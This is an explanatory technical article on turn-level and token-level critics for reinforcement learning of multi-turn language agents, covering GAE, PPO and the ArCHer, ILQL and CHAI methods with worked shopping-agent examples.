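# Turn-level critics and hierarchical actor-critic training for multi-turn language agents

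## Background: learning from a reward at the end of a task

A language agent is a language model that carries out a task by exchanging messages with something outside itself, such as a website, a game, a command line or a person. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the agent by letting it attempt the task, scoring the attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusting the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many agent tasks, the agent receives a reward only once, after the last message. The training method must therefore determine which of the agent's messages, and which words in them, contributed to the reward. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One approach is to train a second model, the critic, to predict from any point in the task how well the attempt will end. The model that acts is called the actor, or policy.

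### One episode, two descriptions

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a red cotton shirt under 30 dollars. The agent types a search query, and the shop returns a page with several shirts that fit the request. The agent then opens a polyester shirt and, in its next response, presses the buy button. The episode ends with a reward of 0 because the material is wrong. A turn is everything the agent writes between the end of one observation and the shop's next response, so this episode has three turns. The whole sampled run is a rollout, which many papers call a trajectory.

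RL describes any such run with a state (the information the agent has when it acts), an action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. For a language agent, each of these terms can be defined in two ways, because the model generates its responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

| | Turn view | Token view |
|---|---|---|
| State | The request and all text so far, up to the latest page | The same text plus the unfinished part of the current response |
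| Action | One whole response | One token |
| Reward | 0 after the first two turns, then the final score | 0 after every token but the last, then the final score |
| Next state | The shop adds a page | Usually the same text with one more token; the shop adds a page only when a response is complete |
| Discount | γ once per turn | γ once per token |
| Length of the example | 3 steps | About 300 steps, at 100 tokens per response |

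The state in both columns is a record of text, and the agent cannot see the shop's database. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as the general case, in which the agent keeps an internal state and updates it with each new observation. Some training methods shorten the record to the last few turns to save space, and the state is then the remaining text.

The effect of a discount depends on whether each step is a turn or a token. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of the shopping episode keeps 98% of its weight at the first turn, two steps earlier, but only about 5% at the first token, 299 steps earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that practitioners who tune chat models usually set γ = 1, since they care about the completion as a whole and have no reason to prefer early tokens. He adds that many implementations treat the entire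 completion as one action. Under that treatment, credit has to be divided only when a task has several turns.

### Return, value and advantage

The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, each discounted by its distance:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The return is 0 from every point in the shopping episode. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the actor acts as usual. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the actor first takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and γ = 1, both values are probabilities of success.

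Suppose a critic puts the value at 0.5 before the search, 0.7 before the choice of a shirt, and 0.2 before the purchase. A plausible interpretation is that the search improved the agent's prospects, opening the polyester shirt damaged them, and a small chance remained that the agent would notice the mistake and go back.

The advantage is the difference between the two quantities, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than the actor's current average choice in the same state, so a mediocre response can have a positive advantage if the actor usually does worse. Murphy points out that the advantage averages to zero over the actor's own choices.

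The Q-value of an action also equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the state it leads to. Within a response, this holds exactly because adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome. At the end of a turn, it holds only on average over the environment's possible replies, because a search engine or a human user may answer the same message differently each time.

### The policy gradient and PPO

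Policy gradient methods change the actor directly. They take each action in a rollout, find the direction in parameter space that would make the action more probable, and move along that direction in proportion to a weight for how well things went:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here J is the expected return, θ is the actor's parameters, π_θ(a | s) is the probability the actor gives to action a in state s, and Ψ is the weight. In Lambert's derivation, the log-probability of a rollout is a sum of the actor's terms and the environment's terms. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. The formula therefore contains nothing about how the shop works, and the trainer needs only samples. For the same reason, the shop's text adds nothing to the loss, although the agent reads it.

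The policy-gradient formula works whether an action is a whole response or a single token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single weight for a turn applies to every token in that turn. Designs that combine a critic over turns with an actor over tokens, such as ArCHer, rely on this identity.

The remaining choice is the weight Ψ. The total reward is valid, but it is 0 in the shopping episode, so the actor would learn nothing from that rollout. Subtracting a baseline, a number that depends only on the state, solves this and can greatly reduce the noise. The expected gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so a term common to all of them averages out. With V as the baseline, the weight estimates the advantage, and the failed purchase counts against the actions that led to it. Lambert writes that the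 advantage is the choice with the lowest variance in theory, provided it can be computed accurately. Critic-free methods instead take their baseline from the average reward of several rollouts of the same task.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a limit on how far one batch of rollouts can move the actor. Sampling is expensive, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on the same batch, and after the first step the actor is no longer the model that produced the data. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the current actor and its probability when it was sampled, and maximizes

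$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over the actions in the batch. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.10 when the actor sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the update raises the probability until it reaches 0.12, where the objective goes flat and the push stops. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. Should other updates drag a token with positive advantage down to 0.05, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pulls the token back up. At the first step on a batch every ratio equals 1, so a trainer who takes only one step per batch never triggers the clipping at all.

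PPO for language models usually works at the token level, with one probability ratio and one advantage per token. Its critic is another copy of the language model that outputs a value estimate before each token, and a separate loss trains this estimate toward a target.

### Targets for the critic

There are two basic ways to set the target. A Monte Carlo target is the return that the rollout produced, which is 0 for all three states in the shopping episode. A temporal-difference (TD) target is the reward of one step plus the critic's estimate of the next state's value, which gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0 for the same states. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

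The two targets can move a value in opposite directions on the same data, as they do here with the first value. If each update moves the critic's values a tenth of the way to their targets, Monte Carlo changes them from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.45, 0.63 and 0.18. TD changes them to 0.52, 0.65 and 0.18.

The choice between the two targets is a tradeoff between variance and bias. The Monte Carlo target is right on average, but any single return may be far from that average. If the true chance of success is 0.5, each return is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes 100 rollouts from the same state to get an estimate with an error of about 0.05. The TD target varies much less because it depends on the randomness of only one step. However, it inherits every error in the critic, and more rollouts do not remove an error that persists because the critic trains on its own estimates.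 TD also learns slowly from a final reward, since each update carries the reward's effect back by only one step. An n-step target lies between the two, using n sampled rewards followed by the critic's estimate.

Methods also differ in whose rollouts the critic and actor learn from. On-policy methods use fresh data from the current actor and then discard it. Off-policy methods also learn from data from earlier versions of the actor or from another policy, usually stored in a replay buffer. Reusing data saves sampling, which matters when each rollout involves dozens of calls to a slow website, but the old data come from a policy that differs from the current actor. The exact correction for this mismatch multiplies the probability ratios of all the actions in a rollout, and the product can become extreme. If the ratio is 1.02 for every token, the product over 300 tokens is about 380. Practical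 methods cap the ratios, which limits the product but introduces some bias.

A critic for Q can avoid much of this. It learns from one stored step at a time, and its TD target needs only the stored reward, the stored next state and a new action from the current actor. Classical Q-learning instead uses the best action in the next state, which is easy to find among four joystick directions but infeasible to find among all possible responses in English. Murphy describes how off-policy TD learning can become unstable when the critic is a neural network. The combination of a neural network, bootstrapping and off-policy data is known as the deadly triad. A common precaution is to compute the targets with an older copy of the critic, so that they do not change with every update.

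### Generalized advantage estimation

The actor faces the same trade-off as the critic, since it needs an estimate of each action's advantage. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which takes its name from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), averages the one-step estimate, the two-step estimate and so on, and gives each longer estimate λ times the weight of the one before. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The average reduces to a short recursion, which starts at the last step and runs backwards:

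$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

The TD residual δ is the amount by which one step turned out better or worse than the critic had predicted. After the final step, the next value and the next advantage are both 0.

In the shopping episode, with γ = 1, the residuals are:

- Search: 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2
- Choice of shirt: 0 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5
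- Purchase: 0 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.2

The recursion then gives these advantages for different settings of λ:

| λ | Search | Choice of shirt | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.69 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

With λ = 1, the update makes the search less probable because of a later mistake, even though the search was good. The critic's later values cancel out of the sum, so the advantage is the return minus the value at the start, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. This error averages out over many rollouts. If the critic's value of 0.7 is correct, seven in ten rollouts that continue from this search succeed and give it an advantage of +0.5, while three in ten fail and give it −0.5. The mean is +0.2, which equals the residual, but the trainer needs to run enough rollouts to estimate it.

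With λ = 0, the search gets its +0.2 immediately, even though the rollout failed. The advantage then depends entirely on the critic's estimates. If the agent's true chance of success after the results page were only 0.3, the correct residual would be −0.2, and the update would reinforce a bad search for as long as the critic's error lasted. Intermediate values of λ move gradually between the two behaviours, and in this example the search's advantage changes sign at λ ≈ 0.35. A trainer who distrusts the critic can therefore raise λ and accept more noise, though critics are attractive in long tasks because they reduce that noise.

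### Four common test environments

Researchers often train multi-turn agents on small simulated tasks, four of which recur in work on turn-level critics. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a written request. ALFWorld gives the agent household chores, such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge, in a text-only simulated home. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares of a grid but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In Twenty Questions, the agent tries to identify a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions, which another model or a program answers.

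## What a turn-level value is, and why it may be easier to learn

A turn-level critic gives one value for each turn and treats the agent's whole response as a single action. In the shopping episode, it gives three values, while a token-level critic gives about 300.

### Values before and after a response

Let h_t be the history at turn t: the request, all earlier responses, and every page up to and including the latest one. Let a_t be the complete response that follows, and G_t the return from turn t onward. The turn-level quantities are then

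$$V^{\text{turn}}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t], \qquad Q^{\text{turn}}(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t, a_t]$$

and the turn-level advantage is Q − V. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define them this way for a single final reward and γ = 1.

V is the value before the response and Q is the value after it, so the trainer reads them at different points in the text. A critic built on a language model usually processes text from left to right, so its output at any position reflects only the text up to that point. The trainer should therefore read V at the last token of the observation, as *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does, and Q at the last token of the response, before the environment's output. V serves as a baseline, which must not depend on the action, and a value read partway through the response would already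 depend on part of it.

Before the shopping agent opens the polyester shirt, the critic's V is 0.7. If Q is 0.25 once the response is complete, the advantage is 0.25 − 0.7 = −0.45. The shop then returns a page, and the next V is 0.2. The last 0.05 of the fall comes from the shop's reply. A trainer who has only V uses the TD residual, 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, which combines the agent's effect with the shop's. If the critic is accurate, the shop's part averages to zero over many replies, but it adds noise to each residual.

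### How token-level values fit between them

With γ = 1, the return from the start of a response is the same sum of rewards whether the steps are turns or tokens, so the turn-level V equals the token-level V before the response's first token. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. Its critic has one output for turn values and another for token values, and both read the same position at the end of the context.

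Inside the response, the token-level value is the average of Q over all the ways the actor might finish the sentence it has begun. It starts at the turn-level V and arrives at the turn-level Q with the last token. For the polyester shirt, the path might look like this:

| Point in the response | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0.70 | |
| The reasoning has listed the cotton shirts | 0.72 | +0.02 |
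| The reasoning has settled on the polyester shirt | 0.27 | −0.45 |
| After the last token | 0.25 | −0.02 |

The changes add up to −0.45, the turn-level advantage. Ren and colleagues use the same cancellation for learned critics. When they add up the token-level TD residuals within a turn, only the values at the turn's two boundaries remain. A turn-level V critic therefore learns only a small subset of the values a token-level critic must learn, and errors in values in the middle of a response cannot affect its advantages.

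### The same gradient from either view

*Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalence as two theorems. They justify its method, HyGAE, which mixes turn-level and token-level advantages. Both theorems assume that the discount for a turn equals γ raised to the number of tokens in that turn. Under Theorem 1, the turn-level advantage, the token-level advantage and any weighted average of the two give the same policy gradient. Under Theorem 2, the two value functions agree at turn boundaries, so one critic can serve both. Theorem 2's wording places the shared value at the "last token", but the history in its formula ends with the observation, so the value is the one before the response.

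Theorem 1 is easiest to explain at γ = 1, where the turn-level advantage is the sum of the token-level advantages in the response. Weighting the 40th token, for example, by this sum adds the other tokens' advantages to its own. The first 39 advantages were already fixed when the actor chose the 40th token, so their sum acts as a baseline and drops out on average. The later advantages average to zero, as any advantage does over the actor's own choices, which leaves only the 40th token's own advantage.

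As printed, the turn-level and token-level values do not match exactly when γ is below 1. The token-level value discounts a turn's reward over the length of the response, because the reward comes at the last token, while the turn-level value counts it in full. For example, if γ = 0.999 and a final response of 100 tokens is certain to earn a reward of 1, the turn-level value is 1 and the token-level value before the first token is about 0.91. The values agree exactly if γ = 1, or if the turn-level value also discounts each reward back to the start of its turn.

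If the objective and the expected gradient are the same, any benefit of the turn-level view has to come from estimation. A learned critic may be more accurate at turn boundaries, or the advantages computed from it may be less noisy. Two practical choices complicate this conclusion. First, trainers rarely match the discounts. Li and colleagues use 0.99 per turn and 1 per token, which slightly favors finishing early in the turn-level version. Second, PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and its probability ratio can cover a token or a whole response. Ren and colleagues prove that the token-level and response-level objectives can differ once the actor has been updated. Their bound on the difference is zero at the first step and grows with the square of the change in next-token probabilities, multiplied by roughly the square of the response length. The ratio need not use the same unit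 as the critic, though. Chen and colleagues combine turn-level advantages with token-level ratios.

There are three arguments that using turns, the coarser unit, makes values easier to estimate. They concern how long the horizon is, how uneven the steps are, and how statistical error accumulates.

### The horizon argument

The gap between discounting per token and per turn, already visible in the shopping episode, widens as episodes get longer. In a task of five turns with 200 tokens each, a discount of 0.99 gives a final reward a weight of about 0.95 if applied per turn and about 0.00004 if applied per token. The GAE parameter λ has a similar effect on sampled rewards. At λ = 0.95, a surprise 100 tokens later enters a token's advantage with a weight of 0.006, while a surprise five turns later enters a turn's advantage with a weight of 0.77. A low γ removes the distant reward from the objective,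 whereas a low λ leaves it there but relies on the critic's values to account for it.

The argument assumes that at least one of γ and λ is below 1, but a token-level trainer can set both to 1. Li and colleagues say it must, because a slight reduction makes the early tokens of a long rollout effectively invisible and training diverges. Their turn-level method worked best on WebShop with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, but they published a comparison of settings only for that method. Chen and colleagues used both levels in a single method, setting both parameters to 1 at the token level and 0.95 at the turn level.

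Setting λ = 1 exposes each token's advantage to the randomness of the whole remaining rollout. The horizon argument is therefore better understood as a claim about convenience, because counting in turns gives the trainer a usable range of λ between the extremes. A token-level trainer can get a similar decay, since a λ of 0.9995 decays over 200 tokens about as much as a turn-level λ of 0.9 does over one turn. However, the token-level decay over a turn then depends on response length, which is hard to avoid.

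Zhang and colleagues also derived bounds on the bias and variance of the two advantage estimators, using the same λ for both and matched discounts. With γ = 0.99 per token, λ = 0.95 and 100-token responses, the bias is at most 1.03 times the critic's largest error for the turn-level estimator and 1.83 times for the token-level one, but the variance bound is about 33 times larger for turns. The larger variance bound is expected because turn-level GAE uses sampled outcomes for a whole response before λ has any effect, which makes it closer to a Monte Carlo estimate. At λ = 1, the turn-level and token-level bounds are the same. As γ approaches 1, the bias bounds also converge but the variance bound remains larger for turns, so these formulas do not favour turns in the undiscounted setting that many trainers use.

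The horizon argument also applies to training the critic. One-step TD carries a reward back one step per update, so reaching the start of this task takes about 1,000 successive updates in tokens but five in turns. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns a Q-value for every token from stored data, took more than ten days to converge on one of the paper's tasks, while filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates the best rollouts, took less than a day. The comparison is only suggestive, because filtered cloning trains no critic. Monte Carlo targets avoid the slow propagation, but they estimate the values of the policy that produced the rollout. A method that reuses old data therefore needs bootstrapping to estimate the current actor's values, and it benefits from the shorter chain.

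### The argument from uneven steps

Li and colleagues argue that a critic learns less accurate values in the token view because most steps add one token, while the step that ends a response also adds an entire web page. They argue that the critic regresses toward an average of the two kinds of step, which makes the advantages less accurate too. In the turn view, every step has the same form, one response followed by one observation. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes the related point that token-level transitions become non-deterministic in multi-turn tasks because the environment's feedback enters the state.

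Li and colleagues did not measure the critic's error, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. A value function depends on the state and not on how the agent reached it, so uneven steps matter only if the critic's training target includes the value of the next state. Li and colleagues prescribe γ = λ = 1 for token-level PPO. With that setting, the usual target at every token is the return of the rollout, which does not include the next state's value, so uneven steps are an unlikely cause of trouble there.

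When the target bootstraps, the implementation can remove part of the problem. The token-level recursion of Chen and colleagues goes directly from the last token of one response to the first token of the next, skipping the observation, so the critic never has to value a position halfway through a web page. The jump in content remains, since a page can change the agent's prospects far more than a typical token does. The turn-level critic faces the same jump at every step.

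### The statistical argument

Zhou and colleagues formally compare turn-level and token-level critics by analysing fitted policy evaluation, a simplified form of critic training. The procedure starts from some Q-function, computes one-step targets (the reward plus the discounted Q-value at the next step), fits a new Q-function to these targets by regression, and repeats. The final critic is the average of all the fitted functions. They apply the procedure to turns and to tokens, with discounts chosen so that the start of every turn has the same value in both cases. The analysis depends on two conditions.

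Bellman completeness requires that, for any function the critic's architecture can express, the architecture can also express the one-step targets computed from that function. Otherwise each round of regression adds an error that more data cannot remove. *ArCHer* states in Lemma 1 that completeness for tokens implies completeness for turns, so the turn-level requirement is weaker. Intuitively, a turn-level step is a sequence of token-level steps, and a critic that can represent the result of each step can also represent the result of the whole sequence.

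Data coverage is measured by comparing how often the current actor reaches each state and action with how often that pair occurs in the stored rollouts, and taking the largest ratio. If the actor now opens the seller's page in 10% of cases and the old data contain this in 1%, the largest ratio is at least 10, and the critic has to estimate the value of a common action from few examples. Lemma 2 shows that the largest ratio is the same for turns and tokens, even though there are vastly more possible responses than tokens, because both views divide the same rollouts.

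Under these conditions, Theorem 1 in *ArCHer* bounds the mean squared error of the estimated advantages. In the paper's summary, the token-level bound is larger by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a response. For L = 64 and γ = 0.95 the factor is 7.6. In terms of the typical size of an error, which is the square root, it is about 2.8. Two effects pull in opposite directions:

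- The token-level critic bootstraps about L times as often over the same stretch of text, so errors have about L times as many chances to accumulate.
- Each response supplies L token-level transitions for the regression, and the analysis credits the token-level critic with L times as much data. This reduces its error by a factor of √L.

The second effect favors the token-level critic more than it should, because the 64 transitions of one response are far from independent. The formal version in the appendix also multiplies one term of the token-level bound by L^(1/4), which widens the gap.

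The theorem compares upper bounds on the two critics' errors, so it does not prove that turn-level critics are more accurate. If the bounds were 1 for the turn-level critic and 7.6 for the token-level critic, actual errors of 0.9 and 0.5 would satisfy them. The bounds also apply to errors in different quantities, the advantage of a complete response and the advantage of a single token, which is often much smaller. The proof covers only repeated one-step bootstrapping. A token-level critic that learns directly from returns, as in PPO with λ = 1, does not build up error along a chain of its own estimates, so the factor does not apply to it. The result therefore supports turn-level critics mainly in off-policy TD learning, the setting for which Zhou and colleagues designed theirs.

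### The cost of one value per turn

Chen and colleagues object that turn-level methods distinguish between responses but not between the decisions within a response. In the shopping example, all 100 tokens of the second response receive −0.45, including those that correctly listed the cotton shirts. The update therefore makes the useful reasoning less probable along with the mistake.

Theorem 1 in HyGAE implies that this misplaced credit averages out over many rollouts, so it adds noise to the policy gradient but does not bias it. The noise grows with the length of the response. When the values are exact, the advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated, and the variance of the turn-level advantage is the sum of their variances. If each of 500 tokens contributes equally, the weight on every token has 500 times the variance of that token's own advantage. There would be no reason to prefer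 turns if the token-level critic were perfect, so the case for turn-level values depends on how much less accurate a learned critic is inside a response than at its boundaries.

Ren and colleagues compared how much a token-level critic's values vary between turns and within them, using 2,048 rollouts (16,323 turns) from one training run of a search agent. In the median rollout, differences between turn averages accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the critic's values. The variance between turns exceeded the variance within turns in 93.8% of rollouts. These figures describe the critic's predictions, not the true chances of success. Values that stay nearly flat within a turn could mean that most tokens have little effect on the chance of success, or that the critic cannot tell which tokens affect it.

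## ArCHer, a critic over turns that trains an actor over tokens

ArCHer is a method for training a language agent with two models. A critic learns the values of whole responses from stored rollouts, and an actor that writes one token at a time learns from those values. Zhou and colleagues designed it in 2024 to overcome the limits of two earlier methods. ILQL learned a value for every token, while CHAI learned a value for every response but never updated the model that wrote the responses.

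### Two earlier designs

Both methods use offline RL, which trains on a fixed set of rollouts without letting the agent act during training. This suits dialogue, where practice on real people is expensive, but it makes Q-learning risky. The Q-learning target uses the value of the action the critic rates highest in the next state, and the critic can greatly overestimate an action that isn't in the data. Because the agent never tries that action during training, nothing corrects the estimate.

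Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, avoided the search for a best action. Their method, ILQL, trains Q toward the reward plus the discounted V of the next state, one token at a time. V learns from the Q-values of tokens that do occur in the data, through a loss that weights errors unevenly:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,(Q - V)^2\,\big], \qquad w = \tau \ \text{ if } Q > V, \quad w = 1-\tau \ \text{ otherwise}$$

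With τ = 0.5 this is ordinary regression, and V settles at the average. With τ = 0.9, the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. If the data contain two equally common continuations of the same text, with Q-values of 0.7 and 0.2, V settles at 0.65 instead of 0.45. This is close to the value of the better continuation, and the critic never has to score a token from outside the data. ILQL can therefore combine the good parts of different rollouts. If one stored rollout has a good search followed by the wrong purchase, and another reaches the same results page and ends with the right purchase, the search gets a value close to that of the second ending.

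ILQL doesn't train a separate actor. It takes a model that imitates the data, multiplies the probability of each possible next token by exp(β(Q − V)), and rescales the results to sum to one. The parameter β sets how strongly the values influence the text. In one test, the agent asked questions about a hidden image and lost points whenever the reply was yes or no. ILQL scored −5.57, while a model that imitated only the best dialogues scored −7.48 and one that imitated all of them scored −10.85.

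Snell and colleagues also compared ILQL, which assigns a value to each token, with a version that assigns one value to each whole response. ILQL scored higher and generated text about four times faster. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic's unit, because ILQL also searched more thoroughly. It steered every token as the model wrote it, whereas the other version chose among several complete samples.

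The same test included CHAI, which has one value per response. It scored about as well as ILQL when well tuned, but it was more sensitive to its settings and more than twice as slow. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on human dialogues and then trained a small network to predict Q for a complete response. For a stored response with reward r and next state h′, the target in the basic version is

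$$r + \gamma \max_i \bar Q(h', a_i)$$

Here the a_i are responses that the language model proposes for the next state, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. The maximum covers only responses that the language model is likely to write, so the critic does not have to score arbitrary strings. On the agent's turn, the language model proposes five responses, the critic scores them, and the agent picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked.

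Verma and colleagues tested CHAI as the seller in negotiations over Craigslist advertisements. Against five simulated buyers, the best variant reached a deal in 88.7% of negotiations and earned 67% of the list price on average, counting failed deals as zero. GPT-2 without the critic reached a deal in 32.9% and earned 21%. A turn-level critic can therefore improve results considerably without changing the language model. But part of the gain may come from better prices, because CHAI also sampled five prices and scored every combination of price and sentence.

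Ranking can only choose among the responses that the frozen language model samples. If the model opens a suitable cotton shirt in only 5% of its samples, five candidates include at least one such response about 23% of the time, and better ranking cannot raise that figure. ArCHer removes this limit by training the actor as well as the critic.

### One turn through the training loop

Zhou and colleagues describe the task as two nested decision processes, one over turns and one over tokens. Each episode of the token-level process is a single response, and its only reward comes from the turn-level critic. This process needs no interaction with the environment, so the trainer can use methods for tuning single responses, with the critic replacing the usual reward model.

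Each iteration of the main version has four steps, shown here with the settings for most of the tasks:

1. The current actor attempts the task 128 times. A replay buffer stores every turn as a history, a response, a reward and the next history.
2. The trainer updates the critic 50 times on batches drawn from the whole buffer, including turns from much older actors.
3. If the design includes a token-level baseline, the trainer updates it.
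4. The trainer updates the actor three times.

In the shopping episode, the second turn enters the buffer as the text up to the results page (h), the response that opened the polyester shirt (a), a reward of 0, and the same text extended by that response and the shirt's page (h′). The critic consists of a Q-model and a V-model with these losses:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a,r,h')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(h,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(h')\big)^2\Big]$$

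$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim D,\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\big(V(h) - \bar Q(h,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

D is the buffer, π is the current actor, and a bar marks a delayed copy that moves part of the way toward the current model after each update. This example uses γ = 1, as the earlier ones did, although the WebShop runs used 0.9. The delayed V of the shirt's page is 0.2, so the target for Q is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, and the update lowers Q from 0.25 toward that target.

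To train V, the trainer takes the same history from the buffer and has the current actor write new responses in place of the stored one. It then moves V toward the delayed Q-values of these new responses. If three in four open a cotton shirt, with a Q of 0.85, and one in four opens the polyester shirt, with a Q of 0.25, V settles at 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.70.

This step lets ArCHer learn from old data without probability ratios. The stored record of how the shop reacted stays valid when the actor changes, and the new samples show how often the current actor gives each response. If the actor later opens a cotton shirt nine times in ten, V rises to 0.79 without another visit to the shop.

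Critics trained by bootstrapping tend to overestimate values. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues train two copies of each model, with separate output layers on one shared text encoder, and use the smaller prediction of each pair. If the two Q-values for the polyester response are 0.25 and 0.40, and the two V-values are 0.70 and 0.74, the advantage is 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45. Taking the smaller V raises the advantage, since the trainer subtracts it, but V is the same for every response to a given history, so it does not affect how the responses compare.

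For the actor update, the trainer again samples new responses to stored histories. The critic's advantage serves as a reward at the end of each response, and every token receives it as its weight:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim D,\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\sum_i A(h,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a^i \mid h, a^{<i})\Big]$$

Here a^i is the i-th token of the response and a^{<i} is the text before it. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient without PPO's clipping. A new response that opens the polyester shirt gets −0.45 on all its tokens, and one that opens a cotton shirt gets +0.15. These responses are never sent to the shop, because only the history comes from a real episode.

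Zhou and colleagues offer an optional token-level baseline to reduce the noise that comes from using a single weight for a long response. The baseline is another model, which predicts the final advantage from the part of the response written so far. The trainer subtracts this prediction from each token's weight.

In the token-level example from the previous section, the value started at 0.70 and fell to 0.27 once the reasoning had settled on the polyester shirt. From that point, an accurate baseline predicts an advantage of 0.27 − 0.70 = −0.43. The remaining tokens get −0.45 + 0.43 = −0.02, so the update barely changes their probabilities. The tokens before the mistake still get about −0.45.

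### How errors in the critic reach the actor

In PPO with λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. ArCHer replaces the sampled return with the critic's prediction, so an error in how the critic compares two responses changes the actor's reward.

Suppose Q is 0.90 for a response that buys the first search result without opening it, while the true chance of success is 0.30. With V at 0.70, the actor is trained on an advantage of +0.20 when the correct value is −0.40, so the response becomes more probable. Training tends to steer the actor toward such errors because it favours any response with a high predicted value, and the actor's objective has no penalty for moving away from the initial model. CHAI is less exposed to this problem because its agent can only choose among a few samples from a fixed model.

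During online training, new rollouts can correct the error. The actor begins to buy the first result in real episodes, the failures enter the buffer, and Q falls. Zhou and colleagues also train only the critic for the first 10 or 20 iterations. After that, they update the critic about 17 times for each update of the actor.

Offline training has no such correction, and the offline variant of ArCHer uses different losses for both models. The critic follows implicit Q-learning (IQL), the general method behind ILQL, and so uses the same uneven loss for V. The printed loss samples responses from the current actor, but an appendix describes the critic's update as independent of the actor, which is true only if the responses come from the data. The actor learns by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates each stored response with weight exp(βA), so the critic never has to score a newly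 generated response. With β = 5, a response with an advantage of +0.15 gets a weight of 2.1 and one with −0.45 gets 0.11, so the actor imitates the first about 20 times as strongly.

Zhou and colleagues compared several combinations on a stored dataset for Twenty Questions. An agent loses one point for each question that doesn't name the hidden word, so it scores −20 if it never guesses correctly.

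| Critic | Actor | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | AWR | −14.1 |
| SARSA (the target uses the stored next response) | AWR | −14.5 |
| IQL | REINFORCE plus imitation | −15.3 |
| None | Imitation of the best rollouts | −15.4 |
| None | Imitation of all rollouts | −16.8 |
| IQL | REINFORCE | −20 |

The best and worst results both use an IQL critic, so how the actor uses the critic matters at least as much as the critic itself. Zhou and colleagues argue that the score fell to −20 because the critic cannot accurately estimate the values of responses outside the data. They did not measure the critic's errors directly, but their explanation fits the rise to −15.3 when the actor also imitates the data. IQL and SARSA differ by only 0.4 points. The paper reports averages without error ranges and describes this part of the work as preliminary.

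### The online experiments

In the main experiments, the actor was a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters, and the critic used RoBERTa-base, a model that encodes text but does not generate it. Every method started from an actor already trained to imitate suboptimal examples of the task. The learning curves show the median of three runs with different random seeds.

Two of the five tasks were versions of Twenty Questions, one with 157 possible words and the other with ten. In a third, Guess My City, the agent could ask any question about one of 100 cities and received answers in free text. A small language model answered the agent's questions in all three guessing games. The other two tasks were WebShop, which gave a score between 0 and 1 according to how closely the purchase matched the request, and Detective Game, a text adventure about a murder.

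Zhou and colleagues used three main baselines:

- **PPO** at the token level.
- **Filtered behaviour cloning**, which imitates the best 10% of recent rollouts.
- **CHAI**, adapted to learn from new rollouts and limited to five candidate responses. Even with five, it took about four times as long to run as ArCHer.

They also tried a token-level version of deep Q-learning, but it never achieved a non-zero result and they left it out.

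ArCHer had the best final performance on WebShop and the three guessing games, and it matched the best baseline on Detective Game. Filtered cloning improved quickly and then plateaued. CHAI also improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended lower. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the frozen actor limited CHAI's performance, while ArCHer needed time at the start to reduce its critic's errors.

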